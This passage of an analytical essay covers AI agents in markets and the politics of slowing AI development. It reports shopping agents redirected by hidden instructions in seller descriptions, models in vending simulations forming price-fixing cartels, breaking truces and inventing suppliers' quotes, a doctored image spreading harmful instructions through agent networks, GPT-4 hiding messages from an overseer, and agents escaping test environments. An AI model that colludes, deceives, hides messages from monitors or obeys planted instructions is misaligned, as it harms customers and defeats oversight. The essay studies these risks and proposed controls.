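When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available.

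The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, doing so 60–100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Some never waited for a second. GPT-4.1 was among the models least likely to take the first offer, but when it shopped for contractors it still did so 60% of the time and took the third only 13.3%. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

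Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. This looks right for the agents' tendency to accept offers too quickly. An agent that waited for three offers and compared them would get its own customer a better deal, whatever the other agents did, so developers can fix this through ordinary training. The experiments used 2025 models, and newer ones may already be less quick to accept.

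In another test, some businesses advertised fake awards, invented reviews or hid instructions to the shopping agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often got GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. A selling agent that writes such a description may be serving its business well, so aligning it better with that business wouldn't stop it. Better shopping agents would, however, make such descriptions less profitable.

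A flaw in one agent can also change what is profitable for everyone else. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shoppers, and customers lose out without anyone having made an agreement. Microsoft's simulated market couldn't have shown this, because its agents didn't learn from one transaction to the next.

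### Cartels at the vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has them compete in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. Each model manages its own vending machine at the same location, and the models can send each other messages. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices.

Later models varied a lot in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose price-fixing. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

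A cartel doesn't always last. Reece (2026) relays an example from a TechCrunch article about a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others not to sell for less than $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14 to be the cheapest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

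Customers are better off when a model breaks a promise to fix prices, but the behaviour is still worrying because a model that breaks this kind of promise so readily may break others. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar schemes.

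The instructions push the models towards this behavior. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's part in testing Claude models, says that the Arena prompt for Claude Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Anyone who uses that prompt is asking for profit above nearly everything else, so it is hard to say how these models would behave for an ordinary shop owner. But most owners would not want to risk prosecution for a few extra cents per bottle, and to that extent the models are failing their own principals. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggests that training can make them behave better.

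Better behaviour may reduce an agent's profits, though. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but the model made less money than its predecessor. Results from one model aren't enough to establish that honesty caused the drop. If it did, owners who choose agents by profit will tend to choose less honest ones, and developers that train their models to behave well will lose customers to those that don't.

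### When every agent runs on the same model

Few companies train the most capable models, so many agents will probably run on the same handful of models. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail each day and the others can take over their work. If the agents all share a model, and the same unusual input triggers the same fault in all of them, nothing goes wrong on most days, but all 1,000 fail at once three or four times a year. Each agent fails equally often in both cases, so testing one agent wouldn't reveal the difference.

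Attackers can also exploit interactions between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated networks of up to a million agents, in which a single doctored image made agents pass harmful instructions to others during routine conversations. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only logarithmically with its size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

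Using a variety of models, the obvious solution, can create conflicts between them. In the driving experiment, the American and Indian versions got in each other's way because their training differed.

Similar agents may even cooperate more easily. Suppose the two labs in the prisoner's dilemma leave the decision to copies of the same AI, and each copy thinks the other will make the same choice with probability s. Being careful earns a lab 3 if the copies choose alike and 1 if they don't, for an average of 1 + 2s. Going fast earns it 2 if they choose alike and 4 if they don't, for an average of 4 − 2s. Being careful is better if s is above 75%.

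Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. If AI systems do reason like this, it could help two labs avoid a race, but it could also help two shops keep their prices high.

### Designing the market

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that group behaviour could matter even more than these experiments suggest. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth combine the results into a financial report. With enough agents and skills, such a network, which they call a "patchwork AGI", might be able to do anything a person can. A lab's usual tests would miss it because they examine one system at a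 time.

Their main proposal is to have agents trade in a market designed for safety. Monitored gateways would separate it from the open internet, and it would have rules such as these:

| Rule | How it would work |
|---|---|
| **Identity** | Every agent has an unforgeable digital ID linked to its legal owner, so that somebody answers for what it does |
| **Reputation** | Agents build up a record of past behaviour, and those that betray trust quickly lose access |
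| **Deposits** | An agent puts down money before it takes on a high-stakes task, and loses it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence |
| **Taxes on harm** | Agents pay for the costs they impose on others. One that fills a shared database with repetitive text pays a high fee, because the clutter makes everyone's searches worse |
| **Circuit breakers** | If trading suddenly speeds up or one group grabs too many resources, the system slows the agents down or pauses the market |

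The market is the outermost of four layers of protection. In the other three, agents would have to meet basic safety standards before entering the market, people and automated systems would watch for trouble, and governments would set liability rules and insurance requirements.

Taxes on harm address the failures that better alignment can't. In the reservoir example, a fee of more than 2.5 per action would make every agent hold back. But the market's operator has to know roughly how much harm an action does, which Tomašev and colleagues admit is often hard to estimate in advance. Deposits have to be large if cheating is hard to detect. If an agent can gain 100 by cheating and the overseer catches one case in five, only a deposit of more than 500 will deter it.

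Reputation could backfire, because it rewards agents for keeping their promises, including promises to fix prices. If the market had tracked reputations well, Sol might have stuck to $2.15, and customers would have paid more. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want operators to look for signs of price-fixing in the pattern of transactions. That should work fairly well against vending machine cartels, which leave messages behind. The agents in the pricing experiment left only their prices, so an operator would need a good estimate of the competitive price to detect overpricing. Circuit breakers wouldn't help much there either, since they respond to sudden changes and not to prices that stay a little too high for years.

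The layers make up for one another's weaknesses only if they fail for different reasons, as the proposal acknowledges. If four layers each miss 10% of attacks, independently of one another, one attack in 10,000 gets through all four. But if the agents, the overseer and the automated monitors all run on the same model, an attack that gets past one may get past the rest, and the share that gets through could be much closer to one in ten.

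Tomašev and colleagues still think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. An operator can record and regulate what agents send each other, whereas it is very hard to tell what is going on inside one model. This is a good argument as long as people can understand the messages. GPT-4 has successfully hidden messages from an overseer, which suggests that people won't always be able to.

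### Who can fix what

A designed market needs somebody to run it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine who is able to act when agents from different organisations meet. They prepared the report for the Australian government's industry department, and they divide deployments into three tiers:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
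| **Singular governance** | One organisation controls them all | Anthropic's swarms of game developers |
| **Federated governance** | Several organisations accept common rules in a shared environment | An online marketplace where AI agents shop and sell |
| **Open environments** | No central authority, though various bodies may each govern a part | Agents that meet strangers on the open internet |

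A company whose own agents interfere with each other can retrain them, reorganise them or switch them off. In a shared marketplace, it can fix only its own agents and has to rely on the operator to deal with the rest. On the open internet, there may be no operator. Each wider setting adds new kinds of failure and leaves any one organisation less able to deal with them.

The DeepMind proposal fits the middle tier best. Its market has a directory of agents, an entry requirement and someone with the authority to stop trading, none of which the open internet has. Reid and colleagues are more cautious about what anyone can build. They identify the controls each organisation can use now and the risks no existing body can handle, and leave governments to decide what to do about those risks.

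Tomašev and colleagues would have a company join a market that does not exist yet, while Reid and colleagues would have the company first work out which tier a system is in and whether to deploy that system at all. A bank could make that assessment this year, and might decide to let its agents deal only with known partners.

Reid and colleagues leave out cases in which the people behind the agents break rules they have agreed to. This omission is reasonable for a guide to businesses under the same courts, but rival states have no such court, and a government can order its agents to ignore market rules it finds inconvenient.

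## Can rival developers and states hold each other to commitments?

Almost every proposal for slowing AI development relies on rivals keeping promises to each other, but companies can break inconvenient rules, including their own. By late 2026, there was a short record of how AI companies treat such promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

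Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic could easily conclude that it wasn't leading, since OpenAI was roughly level with it.

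Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the dropped commitment.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that is careful while others are not loses. But competitors were already racing in 2023, so the company gave up its promise under the kind of pressure the promise was supposed to withstand. Rivals had little reason to rely on the promise because nobody else could hold Anthropic to it.

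### The White House accord

A joint promise seemed possible in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on Saturday, September 12. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now wants the government to use for AI.

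webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the text. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
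2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may make sense. But there are no penalties for breaking the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It also sets no limit on the pace of development, so Gan doubted that it would slow the race.

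Signatories and officials disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The audits could well prevent some accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments, and a good auditor might find the weaknesses that made this possible. But the accord is weak as a promise between rivals. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company with undemanding controls could pass. The results go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires it to show them to anyone else, so its rivals could not be sure that it had kept its word.

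Elon Musk had proposed something closer to mutual inspection two weeks earlier. Abdullahi's *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan* (2026) describes his proposal that rival companies test each other's models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's models, but those models were already public. Rivals would have an incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them and to learn what they could about how the model works.

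### What competition law allows

American labs that agree to slow down may be breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause restricts output, so a court might condemn it without considering whether it made anyone safer.

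Felstead assesses four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed in 2023. In each case, a model's failure in a test for dangerous capabilities is the signal to stop:

| Kind of pause | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Contract between labs** | If one lab's model fails, they all pause | High, because a court may treat it as a plain restriction of output |
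| **Shared auditor** | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed | Uncertain, though objective tests by an independent auditor would help the labs' case |
| **Legal requirement** | The government orders the labs to pause | None |

The labs' statements of 12 September led to a lawsuit within a week. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies on behalf of all such customers. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

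Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the labs "or at least enable" them. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver. Both remarks are now in the lawsuit, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

The law therefore favours a pause without an agreement, which is the hardest kind to sustain. Courts have held that companies don't break Section 1 merely by watching and responding to each other. In principle, two labs could slow down together in this way, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But each would need to know whether the other had slowed, and exchanging sensitive business information is a legal risk. A government could solve this by requiring the pause or by permitting the labs to arrange one. That would also show whether competition law had been stopping them.

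### Washington and Beijing

American permission wouldn't bind Chinese labs, and neither government had made a commitment to the other by late 2026. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

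Chinese officials have talked more about losing control of AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk in a recent speech, but says the remark is hard to interpret. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Such statements may reflect real concern, but they are easy to make and don't commit China to anything. Trump's condition about China is just as hard to interpret, because a leader could set it whether or not he was willing to stop if China did.

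### What arms control teaches

States much more hostile to each other than OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some arms agreements for decades. They have broken others almost immediately.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty (1922)** | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Large warships are hard to hide | Navies competed in cruisers instead, and Japan left at the end of 1936 |
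| **Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963)** | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Instruments could detect tests from far away | It held, but the superpowers went on testing underground |
| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | All biological weapons | There were no inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| **INF Treaty (1987)** | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors visited bases and factories | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, but the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |

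*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cites the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of how shared danger can lead adversaries to restrain themselves. But the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing it, so the convention better illustrates what happens when nobody can check compliance. Biological research can serve medicine or war, and the two can look the same from outside. AI poses the same problem because a data centre can serve customers one week and train a dangerous model the next.

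The test ban lasted partly because it excluded the tests that the two sides couldn't agree on how to inspect. An AI treaty could similarly start with the activities that are easiest to observe. But countries that accept a limit on one thing tend to compete harder in whatever remains unlimited, as happened with the naval treaty.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are a good place to start checking commitments because so few companies can make them. Felstead describes the Taiwanese company TSMC as having a near monopoly on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML as even more dominant in the machines that print them. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory and register each one. A trusted computer could later check that a chip hasn't moved far by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most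 1,500 km away. These checks wouldn't cover chips that companies bought before the register began.

Large data centres are also hard to hide, as Epoch AI showed by estimating the capacity of Horinger from satellite images. Large training runs are hard to hide too, because they need so many chips and so much power. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train and each H100 chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training it in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and roughly 45 megawatts, enough power for tens of thousands of homes.

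If a developer declares a training run, inspectors can check whether it has described the run honestly. The developer saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors pick some of the intervals between copies at random, repeat the training for those intervals, and compare their results with the saved copies. If the developer has lied about 5% of the intervals and inspectors repeat 50, they have a 92% chance of catching at least one lie. But inspectors would need access to the model and its training data, which companies and governments want to keep secret.

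Other things are much harder to verify. Nobody can reliably tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, can look a lot like serving customers. A stolen model is hard to track because it fits on a few hard drives. No instrument can detect a researcher's new idea. Even with full access to a model, inspectors couldn't prove that it is safe.

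New ideas matter because they make limits on computing power less and less effective. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same model soon needs far fewer chips:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| **1** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| **2** | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| **3** | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

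If a treaty kept its limit at 10^26 operations, then three years later developers could legally train models that would take more than 2 × 10^28 operations today. To keep those models out of reach, the limit would have to fall sixfold every year, and by the third year inspectors would be looking for a few racks of computers.

A treaty on computing power could slow technical progress by also limiting research, since developers find many improvements by running experiments on large numbers of chips. Nobody knows how much that would help. Limits on computing power could probably work for a few years, but they would need constant revision, and each revision would give the parties another chance to disagree.

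### RAND's models of the race

How good inspection has to be depends on what the rivals would do if they trusted each other. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that develops AGI first gets A and the other gets B. Accelerating raises the danger, and if either country does it, both pay a cost, c. The probability that a country wins at the normal pace while its rival accelerates is x, which is less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

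(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the gain is 20. With a cost of 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, but with a cost of 30, the race becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt.

In either case, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, because a second racer adds nothing to the existing danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption about the danger a second racer adds would change the game.

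They also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn smaller rewards from AI until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, and h the extra reward a country gets in that round if both keep to the normal pace, compared with accelerating alone. If the countries stick to one strategy throughout, both can keep to the normal pace when

h > ((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c)

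With a cost of 10, h must exceed about 1.1 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 10 if the chance is 50%. So if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if a rival accelerates, but only if they can detect that it has.

A newer RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), offers less hope that repeated interaction will lead to cooperation. In its one-round game, the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding more rounds, powerful new weapons or the chance to strike first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

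### The argument that it isn't a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* responds to writers who think a treaty is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that kept to a treaty couldn't retaliate against one that broke it. The essay argues that the AI itself can be the deterrent, since the winner of the race may lose control of it and die along with everyone else.

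Suppose winning is worth W, a catastrophe costs D, and the winner has a probability q of losing control. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets zero. A country whose rival has paused therefore does better by pausing too if

(1 − q) × W − q × D < 0

or equivalently if q > W / (W + D). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is only 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't matter here, because a rival that has paused can't win.

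This is closer to RAND's view than the title suggests. Abraham and colleagues also find that the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the danger is large enough compared with the prize. The disagreement is about whether the danger is that large, and whether the people in charge believe it is.

### Assurance or enforcement?

The essay argues that in a stag hunt, a treaty strictly speaking needs only verification and assurance. That is right if each side can be certain about the other, but real inspections leave some doubt. If the sides are equally likely to win a race, and losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when its confidence that the rival will also pause is higher than

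(1 − q) × W / (q × D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

| Chance that the winner loses control | Confidence needed before pausing |
|---|---|
| **5%** | None is enough, because the race is a prisoner's dilemma |
| **12%** | 81% |
| **20%** | 44% |
| **50%** | 11% |

Suppose a government puts the danger at 12% and thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will pause. It should keep building. Now suppose inspectors look for a secret project and find nothing. If they would catch one 80% of the time and never raise false alarms, the government's confidence that its rival will pause rises to 92%. It should then pause, even though nobody has made a threat.

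If the government puts the danger at 5% instead, even perfect inspection alone would not deter it from building. Building while its rival paused would gain it about half the value of winning, so the treaty would need a penalty larger than that. No court can impose such a penalty on a superpower, which is why Plan A relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres.

The essay argues that cooperation with China should be possible by the lab leaders' own estimates of the risk, which seems a little optimistic. Amodei and Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is exactly 10%, and a leader whose estimate is 10% would need complete certainty. One commenter on the essay adds that executives may see superintelligence as their chance to escape ageing and death,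 which would make winning more valuable to them.

The model also assumes that AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it. As in Tan's model, a lab that trusts its own safety work more than its rivals' has more reason to race. Convincing such labs that their safety work is less reliable than they think could help a treaty as much as better inspection would.

### How to find out

The events of autumn 2026 don't show whether the labs are in a stag hunt, where each would rather slow down if the others do too. Anthropic and OpenAI both released more capable models in November, two months after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace. But neither could check what the other was doing, and customers were suing them for having agreed to slow down. Labs would probably race under those conditions even in a stag hunt.

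A government could run a much better test by giving the labs legal permission to slow down together and appointing an inspector they all trusted. If the labs slowed down and stayed slow, they wouldn't need penalties. If a lab kept racing even after the inspector had convinced it that the others had stopped, it would be playing a prisoner's dilemma.

A pause by one lab could also help show whether the labs are in a stag hunt, since rivals would be more likely to follow it if they are. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. Such a pause would work as a test only if it lasted long enough to matter and rivals believed it was real.

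How a lab or state reacts to being inspected is another clue to which game it is in. In a stag hunt, it benefits from proving that it has stopped, because its rival is then more likely to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would rather inspect its rival and avoid inspection itself. Refusing inspection isn't conclusive, since a lab may just fear that inspectors will leak its methods. Refusing even an inspector who reports only whether the lab is keeping to the agreed pace would be stronger evidence of a prisoner's dilemma.

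The answer could also change as AI improves. More capable AI makes winning more valuable, which makes the race more like a prisoner's dilemma, so a treaty that needed only inspections when the parties signed it might need penalties a few years later. But a serious accident could convince leaders that they had underestimated the danger.
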